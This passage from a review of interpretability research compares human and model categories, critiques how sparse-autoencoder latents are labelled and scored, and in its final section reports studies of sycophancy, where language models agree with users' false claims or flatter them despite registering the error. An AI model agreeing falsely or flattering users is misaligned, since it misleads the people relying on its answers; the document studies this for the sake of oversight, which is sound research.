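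The paper scores the result with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the model's groups are identical to the human ones and about 0 if they agree only by chance. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The input vectors reportedly averaged 0.45, but the paper's model-by-model list contains no value above 0.29, so that average is doubtful.

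A score of 0.55 does not show whether the model's groups are narrower or broader than the human categories. Fixing *K* also hides any general tendency toward narrower or broader groups. If a model separates songbirds from seabirds, k-means has one fewer group for everything else and may have to merge fruit with vegetables. The algorithm also favours compact groups, so it could split a spread-out category such as "vehicle" in two. Shani and colleagues showed that the scores barely changed with different starting centres, but they used no other clustering algorithm.

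Agreement was much weaker within categories, such as on whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the cosine similarity of each item to its category name was below 0.2. BERT-large reached 0.38 and CLIP's text encoder 0.53, but only on the smallest dataset, which has 48 items. At the layers that grouped items best, the correlations nearly vanished or turned negative. If the strength of a single "bird" feature were as poorly related to typicality, raising its cut-off would not remove the penguins before the robins.

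### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues turned a trade-off like Rosch's, between detail and economy, into a score, for which lower is better:

*L* = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With *N* items and *n* of them in group *c*,

complexity = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × Σ *n* log₂ *n*,

where the sum runs over the groups. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts.

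Suppose that a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5. With β = 1, the scores are:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |

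The last grouping, which matches the word "bird", scores worse than putting each animal in its own group. K-means would produce the third grouping, which puts the penguin with the seal.

Shani and colleagues found that the models' groups always had a lower *L* than the human categories. They concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. The example suggests a more mundane explanation. The distances come from embeddings, and k-means is designed to minimize distortion in those distances. People's categories did not arise from the same distances, so they would probably have a higher *L* even if people favored compression just as much.

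The best grouping also depends on β, much as an SAE's latents depend on λ. With β = 0.1, putting all four animals together scores best, at about 0.43. Across 13 models, *L* had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about people in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. They argue that human categories are efficient and that language models can arrive at similar ones through the same principle, although some models settle on systems with too few distinctions. Whether people look efficient therefore depends heavily on what the measure counts as lost meaning.

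### Other ways to read the same activations

In "This is a bat", the word "bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment. To avoid such ambiguity, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. They recorded the activation that each model computed from the description. After 24 worked examples, Llama 3 70B produced the intended word 89% of the time.

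Similarities between these activations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.46. The activations also correctly predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They did so in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. When Xu and colleagues plotted the activations, human categories stood out more clearly than they did with the FastText vectors.

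Shani and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B too. The studies used different human data, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a weak result from one way of reading activations is not enough to establish what the model represents. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured words' positions along single directions, each for a particular quality, instead of their overall similarity. These positions correlated highly with people's ratings of the same qualities. Typicality might likewise be easier to find along a suitable direction than by comparing whole vectors.

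### Vision models trained on eight classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, asked how the categories that a vision model learns to distinguish affect its agreement with people. Standard training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, uses 1,000 fairly specific classes. They replaced these with between 2 and 64 broad ones, in four steps:

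1. Compute a vector for every photograph with an existing model, such as CLIP.
2. Find the direction along which the vectors vary most, and divide the photographs at the median to make two classes.
3. Divide them again along the next such direction to make four classes, and so on up to 64.
4. Train a new network from scratch to predict the class, keeping everything else the same.

A label drawn from eight classes carries at most three bits of information, compared with almost ten for 1,000 classes. The classes also do not have to match any word. CLIP's first direction separated natural objects from manufactured ones, but its second had large cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

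The human data came from 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out of three pictures 4.7 million times in total. An earlier project had used these choices to estimate how similar people find 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner took 1,484 of these objects, ranked all 1.1 million pairs by dissimilarity, once for people and once for each network, and correlated each network's ranking with the human one. They used the other 370 objects to choose which network layer to compare, so the choice of layer could not inflate the correlation.

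Networks trained on the CLIP-based classes agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did, even with only two classes. Agreement improved up to eight classes and then levelled off. The eight-class network was closer to people than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects, and it scored above every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on coarse classes with 10,000 photographs produced better agreement than training on 1,000 classes with about a million. Coarse classes also produced better agreement than 1,000 classes in three more modern types of network.

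CLIP learned from captions, so its classes could reflect human ideas about which things belong together. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model proposed the assignments, and the researchers corrected them. A network trained on these classes again matched human similarity judgements better than the 1,000-class network, though slightly less well than the network trained on CLIP's classes. This shows that the effect doesn't require a pretrained model's vectors, but the handmade classes also contain human ideas.

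The content of the classes matters as well as their number. Classes based on broad WordNet categories beat the 1,000 classes only when there were at least ten of them. Classes based on raw pixels, which reflect things like brightness, led to much lower agreement with recordings from the visual cortex.

These results suggest that people and vision models agree most easily on categories much broader than "dog" and "chair". The eight-class network kept animals, food and vehicles apart, as people do, while the 1,000-class network spread them more diffusely. But the human task favours such broad distinctions, because three objects from a list that includes gorillas, engines and asparagus will usually belong to different domains. People can often answer without considering finer differences. Even when Mehta and Bonner reported results for each domain separately, they compared each animal with all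 the other objects, not just other animals. A network could therefore do well on this test without ordering breeds of dog as people do. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a network must learn more than eight classes can teach it to recognise finer categories.

### Why similar groupings do not imply matching features

A network can group animals together without a feature for "animal". Separate features for fur, eyes and legs, each with a different scope, could place animals close to one another. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's units, which kept every straight-line distance between images the same but left far fewer labels with a matching unit. Distances can therefore agree equally well with human judgements whether or not any unit matches a word.

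The reverse error is to conclude that a feature is missing because the grouping is poor. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between sentences from different groups by the average distance within groups. In the language model GPT-OSS-20B, this ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare, but only 1.01 for hateful and other tweets. They describe the second result as a collapse of the distinction between the two groups.

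However, a clear distinction between two groups can have almost no effect on such a ratio. Suppose that an activation consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and that the two groups differ by 4 on one of them. That number alone would be enough to classify about 98% of cases correctly. But the average squared distance would be 2,000 within a group and 2,016 between groups, so the ratio of typical distances would be only 1.004. GPT-OSS-20B could have a good feature for hate speech that does not show up in these distances, and a probe would test for it more directly.

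### Which word a model outputs

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested whether two models that accept images and produce text tend to use basic-level names, as Rosch's students did. The researchers showed the models 28,250 photographs, 50 for each of 565 categories that the dataset's creators treat as basic. They asked for the main subject "in minimal words" and counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name.

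Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic name 60% of the time and Molmo 52%. When the prompt told them to answer as an expert on the object, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues compare this with the way human experts use narrower names in their own field.

This is fairly weak evidence of a preference for the basic level. An answer without the expected word could be a narrower name, a broader name, a synonym or a mistake, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers took 50% as the threshold for a human-like preference, but the students' rate was close to 99%. The expert prompt also made the models use part of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves, which left fewer tokens for the name.

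The words a model outputs depend on more than how it represents the picture. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed with people on typical examples of colours but less on others. Models gave the same colour different names on different objects, and changing a model's language part affected its colour names independently of its visual part. A model's answers about an object and its surroundings can also conflict. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), models saw a single object and had to infer its usual surroundings. They sometimes inferred the right surroundings after misidentifying the object, and the surroundings they gave did not always fit the object they had named.

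Models and people gave quite different answers when asked to name types of basic-level things, such as dogs and firs. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to name types of 187 such things and gave eight models the same task. They ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them. The closest model's top five answers overlapped with people's by 24%. For dogs, that model shared three of its five answers with people, but it listed the beagle and the husky where people listed the dachshund and the chihuahua.

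Some of the difference came from invented answers. Between 18% and 47% of the answers from the six text-only models never occurred in a large collection of Italian web pages. For example, Llama 3.1 70B extended the pattern of "five-armed candelabrum" to one with 13 arms. But the same model listed 26 real types of orchid, while people listed five, so low overlap does not always reflect less knowledge. Most of the models' training text was probably not Italian, which may also have lowered the overlap.

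Pedrotti and colleagues then reversed the task. They gave each model up to ten of the types that people had listed and checked which category name made the sentence "… are types of …" most probable. The models chose the right basic-level name from 187 options in 84% to 98% of cases, but the right broader name, such as "plant" or "vehicle", from just 12 options in only 38% to 64%. Part of this difference arises because the name of a type often contains the basic word, as *abete di Natale* ("Christmas fir") contains *abete* ("fir"). The result still contrasts with the vision networks, whose activations agreed with people about broad domains that the networks had never learned to name.

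A model's typicality ratings can likewise differ from the typicality inferred from its activations. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. Shani and colleagues found much lower correlations, below 0.2, in most models' embeddings. They could not include ChatGPT in that comparison because OpenAI does not release its activations.

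## How accurately people and machines describe a feature

Even when a feature closely matches a word, a person or a language model still has to find that word. Researchers have tried to measure how well people and models do this, but several of the measures turned out to reward something other than a correct description.

### Answering by elimination

Researchers usually used a forced-choice task to test whether people understood a unit in a vision model. Participants saw some images that activated the unit strongly and some that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images would activate it, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

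Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass this test without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the two new images, the other is probably the answer. To check, they reran trials from an earlier study but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy was 60.0% for the convolutional network ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, over 1,840 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

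The earlier study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But that conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Measured as a share of the distance from baseline to a perfect score, people's performance was about 57% for both networks. The control shows that the test inflates scores by different amounts for different models, but it doesn't establish which of these two is easier to understand.

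### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that cannot be solved by eliminating a wrong answer. Both begin by showing an artificial image computed to activate the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap of where the feature activates in each photograph.

In the pointing task, participants see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to fire. The researchers take the heatmap's value at that spot and compute *p*, the share of pixels with lower values. They compute *m* in the same way for the average value of the heatmap. The score, which they call localizability, is

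0.5 × *p* / *m* if *p* is below *m*, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose a feature fires on one small spot, so that 80% of pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.875. A click at exactly the average scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A random click on this heatmap would average only 0.35, because most of its pixels are below the average. Features that fire in one spot are therefore at a slight disadvantage on this scale.

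In the describing task, participants write a short description in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers measure agreement, which is how similar in meaning different participants' descriptions are, and plausibility, which is how well a description fits small crops of the nine photographs, according to CLIP. The crops are taken around the point where the feature fires most strongly, which matters when a feature covers only part of an object. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" fit the whole photographs equally well, but the longer description fits the crops better. Because all the crops come from places where the feature fires, plausibility doesn't show whether a description also fits many places where the feature doesn't fire.

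The study covered six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, which had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for many later uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on the final representation of each model. To compare features with similar roles, they tested the three latents in each model that contributed most to classifying each of 559 photographs of different kinds of thing. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks.

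| Model | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four foundation models are the same size as ViT-B, but all scored below it on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were worst at predicting where DINOv2's features would fire and agreed least about what those features were, yet they felt most confident about their descriptions of them. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood a feature. Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" latents are easy to mistake for background detectors, which suggests how this can happen in DINOv2.

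Some of these gaps held up better than others when the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from six points to between one and two, and the smaller supervised model fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP, but DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind ViT-B. Half of the latents in CLIP's and DINOv3's dictionaries had no close counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, although leaving those latents out changed no model's pointing score by more than about three points.

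Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that serve their tasks but make little sense to people. A more ordinary explanation is that the models were trained differently. The supervised models had learned to sort photographs into named categories, and the study examined the end of the network, where features should be closest to those names. DINOv2 was trained without names, and the captions used to train other foundation models usually describe a whole scene.

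### Why broad agreement helps and fine agreement doesn't

People described a model's features better when those features responded to small, confined areas of an image. This locality correlated with higher scores on all three measures, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. A model's accuracy at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how well people could describe its features.

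The other predictor was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On a large collection of human similarity judgements, this correlated at about 0.85 with each of pointing, plausibility and agreement. On a second collection, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71, which is not significant with so few models. Agreement about fine similarities, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, did not predict any of the three, with correlations from −0.47 to 0.26.

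This makes sense given the participant's task, which is to find what nine photographs have in common. If the model keeps animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, its latents will tend to collect things that people already group together and can easily name, such as "animal foreheads". If it groups things across those domains, the photographs look like a random assortment. Fine similarities only affect the order within a category, so a model could rank butterflies quite differently from people and "butterfly" would still be as good a description. Colin and colleagues also cite evidence that models differ little in fine agreement, which may be another reason, since a property that hardly varies can't explain differences between models.

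Six models are too few to separate the two predictors, but the study's result fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that vision models trained on a few very broad classes came closest to human similarity judgements.

### How a language model writes a label

People can describe a few thousand latents, but a single SAE may have far more. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of single neurons in a smaller model, and most large collections of labels now come from some version of that method. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to explain how a classifier recognises text written by AI. Their procedure has five steps:

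1. Record how strongly the latent fires in each document of a large collection.
2. Pick ten documents, ranging from no activation to the strongest.
3. Cut out a snippet around the most active token in each, and mark every token above 10% of the latent's maximum.
4. Ask a language model for a description of at most 20 words.
5. Show the description and 50 documents to a language model, have it predict how strongly the latent fires in each, and use the correlation with the true order as the score.

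Many pipelines show the labelling model only the strongest examples. They also differ in the prediction they ask for:

- In simulation, the language model predicts the latent's activation on every token.
- In detection, it decides which snippets activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees snippets with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced detection and fuzzing and recommended using them together. A label that captures a snippet's topic but not the words that trigger the latent should do well on detection and worse on fuzzing. They also proposed a way to score a label without asking the language model questions, by measuring whether the label makes activating text easier for the model to predict, compared with other text.

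### Why these scores favour broad labels

Dugan and colleagues give an example of a latent that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the examples follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably write "the name Tom", and the test won't reveal the mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows how the error goes undetected. Suppose "Tom" occurs 1,000 times in a large collection of text, 100 of them after "Hello", and 20 of those 100 are at the start of an email. The first score in the table is the average accuracy on two groups of snippets, one that activates the latent and one drawn at random, in which "Tom" is too rare to appear. For the other score, someone writes new sentences that fit the label, using "Tom" in the same variety of contexts as ordinary text, and counts how many activate the latent.

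| Label | Precision | Recall | Score on activating and random snippets | Score on new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the name "Tom" | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| "Tom" after "Hello" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Hello Tom" at the start of an email | 20% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The usual score penalises a label that is too narrow but does not distinguish a label that is too broad from a correct one. The latent is narrower than its label, since it fires on only a tenth of the cases the label covers. Zhang and Wang trace this criticism of the score back to 2024, when researchers noticed that broad labels scored well even when they were inaccurate. Papers on automatic labelling usually swap the names precision and recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues do.

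Dugan and colleagues checked how often this happens. They had language models convert some of the labels into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can apply exactly, and compared the matches with the places where each latent fired. About half the labels were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too inclusive to varying degrees. The researchers call this check informal, and it probably gives a favourable picture. Search patterns can't check a label such as "deception", and the most important latents in the study responded to things that are very easy to describe, such as the word "thorough" or a double colon after a bold heading.

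In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found more extreme cases on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents with automatic labels. Its label for one latent in Gemma 2 9B was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written to fit this label, did not activate the latent. A sentence about the programming language Dart activated it at 135.5, above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for it, 80.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 had labelled another latent as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it, but invented film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it at 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

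Like the Dart label, the verb label is too broad, although He, Zhao and colleagues describe it as a hallucination. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb and Dart code is programming, so each label fits the cases on which its latent fires, but it also covers a great many on which the latent doesn't fire. The replacement labels may be too narrow, because the published examples do not include "Hates" outside a film title or Dart code without Flutter.

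### How much a score says about one label

The "Tom" example assumes that the language model makes good use of the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well one can do without reading the label. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the way the software chose which tokens to mark gave snippets that did not activate the latent more marks than those that did, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that only counted marks reached 96.9% accuracy (averaged over activating and non-activating snippets), while the language models that read the labels reached 83.8%. Chen had given the rule the number of marks in the non-activating snippets, but a version without that information still reached 90.2% on 500 new latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

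Chen found no sign that the language models followed the number of marks, and the one model retested without this clue scored about the same. The labels were also informative. On ordinary text without such clues, one model's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right label and at 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels. But a figure such as 84% can mislead as a measure of how good the labels are, because a rule that ignores them can score higher.

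Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and 0 means repeated scores for one latent vary as much as scores for different latents. When they only drew a new random sample of text from the same collection, reliability was about zero for simulation in both language models studied, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. When they only reworded the labels, reliability was above 0.8 for both simulation and detection, so the meaning of a label does affect the result. For fuzzing, it was only 0.24 and 0.27 even then.

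Average scores over many latents were much steadier, but for a single latent that matters to an overseer, one score from one sample of text is close to useless. Scores can still help in selecting groups of latents, as another experiment by Dugan and colleagues suggests. For each latent that influenced their classifier, they gave a language model the label and asked it to rewrite a document without that property. The correlation between the resulting change in the classifier's output and the latent's calculated contribution was between 0.36 and 0.81. In every comparison, it was higher when they kept only latents whose labels scored above 0.7. But this test cannot reveal that a label is too broad either, because removing every "Tom" also removes every "Hello Tom".

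The choice of text also affects the label. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that rate news summaries. It found 140 latents in Gemma 3 whose firing tracked human experts' ratings. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 of them, mostly about numbers, code or unrelated topics. Even on a generous count, only about 13% of the labels contained a word related to judging summaries, and many of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters".

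A language model wrote the labels from general web text, and they may be accurate for that text. Haldar and colleagues recorded activations just before the model gave a score from 1 to 5, so it is natural for number-related latents to be active there. The same latents helped predict the experts' ratings, which nobody could have guessed from the label "numbers and currency".

### Testing labels on new text

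The "Tom" example suggests testing a label by writing new text that fits it and checking whether the latent fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. According to Chen's summary of their work, a label can score high and still miss what the neuron does in the model.

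In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to vision models by having an image generator draw what the label describes. They checked the method on output units, whose correct labels are known. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the correct class name scored 0.98 for one network and random names scored 0.47. Labels were generally less accurate for units in earlier layers than in later ones.

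*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the test to find labels. A language model proposes four hypotheses about a latent, writes a sentence to test each one, and checks how strongly the latent fires. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or writes another sentence. Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Qwen3 4B was English negative contractions with "n't", but the latent did not fire on "won't" or "don't", and the final label covered only "can't". Another latent, for locks in computer code, did not fire on a sentence about a door lock.

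Han and colleagues compared these labels with Neuronpedia's on four layers in each of three language models, using GPT-5 for both. Sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels activated the latent 30% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the new labels. An activation counted as a success if it exceeded half the highest value in the original examples. When a language model used the labels to predict activations on existing text, the average correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Overly broad labels would produce this pattern, since they do almost as well as correct labels on existing examples but fail on new sentences. The test covered only ten latents per layer, or 120 in total.

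He, Zhao and colleagues used the same feedback for training. Their labelling model received a latent's direction and proposed several labels. Another language model wrote sentences to fit each label, and the researchers trained the labelling model to prefer labels whose sentences activated the latent strongly. Two rounds of training made the labels more specific. For example, one latent was first labelled "naval ships and their specifications", but sentences written to fit that label never activated it. The later label described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and sentences written to fit it activated the latent every time.

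On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, sentences written from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the latent 21% of the time. The trained model raised this to 46%, but labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the same website reached 39% and 40%, so using a stronger language model was enough to get most of the improvement. The trained model did best on all six layers tested, with success rates from 27% to 58%. It also gave similar labels to latents with clearly different directions less often, at a rate of 3.7% compared with 15.9% for the default labels.

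Training on this feedback can favor labels that are too narrow, the opposite of the risk with the usual scores. In the "Tom" example, the label about emails gets full marks for new sentences even though it misses 80% of the cases. He, Zhao and colleagues based each label's reward on the single sentence that activated the latent most, so a label that covers only the strongest trigger would score very well. They also measured how well labels matched existing text, and the new labels usually did better on that measure too, which suggests that most had not become much too narrow. A full check needs to test labels both where the latent fires and where the label applies.

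### Bad labels and features that resist naming

When a label fails, there may be a better one that nobody has found, or the latent may have no describable pattern. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers try to tell these cases apart for an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. For each latent they inspected, the three researchers saw examples of weak and strong activation and labels from three language models. They could judge the labels correct, decide that the labels had missed a pattern in the wording or context, or find no coherent pattern, which the study calls noisy activation.

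In total, the three experts judged by hand that 142 latents were well explained, 20 had a missed pattern and 61 were noisy. A classifier extended each expert's judgements to the whole dictionary, rating 45% to 51% of the latents as well explained, 43% to 46% as noisy and 5% to 9% as having a missed pattern. If those figures are right, better labelling would help with only a small part of the failures.

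The results are very rough. The researchers compared them with a set of more careful judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The latents judged by hand were also not a random sample, because the software selected some for their difficulty. Automatic scores could not replace the experts, since a baseline that relied on them recognised only 10% of the noisy latents and passed 58% as well explained.

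"Noisy" also means only that the viewer has not found a pattern. For one latent, language models suggested the label "missing". An expert saw few matches in the examples and rejected it, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The patterns in the remaining "can't" and "Hates" cases became clear only when someone tried new sentences. The experts in this study could not do that, so they may have missed similar patterns.

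Other latents have a pattern that is easy to state but that people are unlikely to think of. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label looked accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two latents. This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found with "short".

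How accurately a feature can be described may also depend on its depth in the network. The labels that He, Zhao and colleagues trained were best about a third of the way through Gemma 2 9B and noticeably worse halfway through. Experts who annotated 6,600 vision latents also had the most trouble with the middle layers, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the features themselves.

Colin and colleagues' two tasks offer a way to recognise features that people can learn but not name. Low agreement with low confidence suggests that the examples are ambiguous, whereas an implausible description given with high confidence suggests that people have misread them. If people still click in the right place on a new photograph, they must have learned something about the feature's scope. Success at pointing and success at describing were correlated when the researchers compared whole models, but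 they found individual features that people could locate but not describe. Similarly, Rosch's three-year-olds sorted pictures correctly without knowing the names.

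## One word, several representations: deception and sycophancy

Many of the words that matter most to overseers, such as "deception" and "sycophancy" (flattering a user or agreeing too readily), describe behaviour. A computer cannot check whether behaviour fits these words as it can check the first letter of a token, so researchers usually start from the word and collect examples that fit it. They then find a direction in the model's activations that separates these examples from others, and test it on other kinds of behaviour the word covers. If the direction fails there, the model may have several narrower features where people have one word. But the failure can also come from poor examples or a poor definition of the word.

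### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy into two behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, even though it gives the right answer to a neutral question. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user ("You are brilliant"). The paper compares both with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true, using simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual claims.

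For each behaviour and each layer, they computed a difference in means:

direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The dot product of this direction with a new activation gives a score. They evaluated the scores using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example of anything else. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

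In the early layers of the language model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout the model.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models with these directions. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each behaviour occurred, averaged over layers.

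| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
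| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was less selective on harder questions about common misconceptions. On these questions, steering with the direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the equivalent ratio was 2.9.

This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. The split between the two kinds of agreement has a simpler possible explanation, because they differ only in whether the claim is true. Suppose a model has one feature for agreeing with the user, with direction *a*, and another for giving a true answer, with direction *t*. Let these directions be at right angles and equally long, and let the data contain equal numbers of true and false answers that agree or disagree with the user. The differences in means are then

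sycophantic agreement = ⅔(*a* − *t*)

genuine agreement = ⅔(*a* + *t*)

The two directions are at right angles, even though the model has no feature specific to sycophantic agreement. In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, both directions would be ⅔*a* and their similarity would be 1. Steering would also be selective, because adding *a* − *t* pushes the model towards both agreement and false answers. These effects reinforce each other when the user is wrong and cancel out when the user is right. The experiment therefore counts against a single agreement feature behind both behaviours, but it doesn't establish a separate feature for each. Sycophantic agreement may combine two broader features, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

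*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives some support to this reading. The study ranked attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model, by how differently they responded to users with true and false beliefs. It then ranked them again by how differently they responded to true and false statements on their own. In twelve models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements (69% and 70%). Pandey concludes that these models register the user's error and agree anyway.

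Pandey calls the heads' second task "lying", but the model was only evaluating statements. When seven of the models were told to lie, the overlap with sycophancy was usually smaller, ranging from 25% to 74%. The clearest thing sycophancy and evaluating statements share is a signal that something is false.

### Facts and opinions

A model can also give in to a user on a question that has no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this opinion sycophancy with factual sycophancy. In their conversations, the user either made a false claim, which the assistant corrected, or stated a strong opinion, on which the assistant stayed neutral. The user then pushed back, and the model under study wrote the next reply. The researchers trained probes to recognise replies in which the model gave in, using 500 examples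 of each outcome for each kind of sycophancy.

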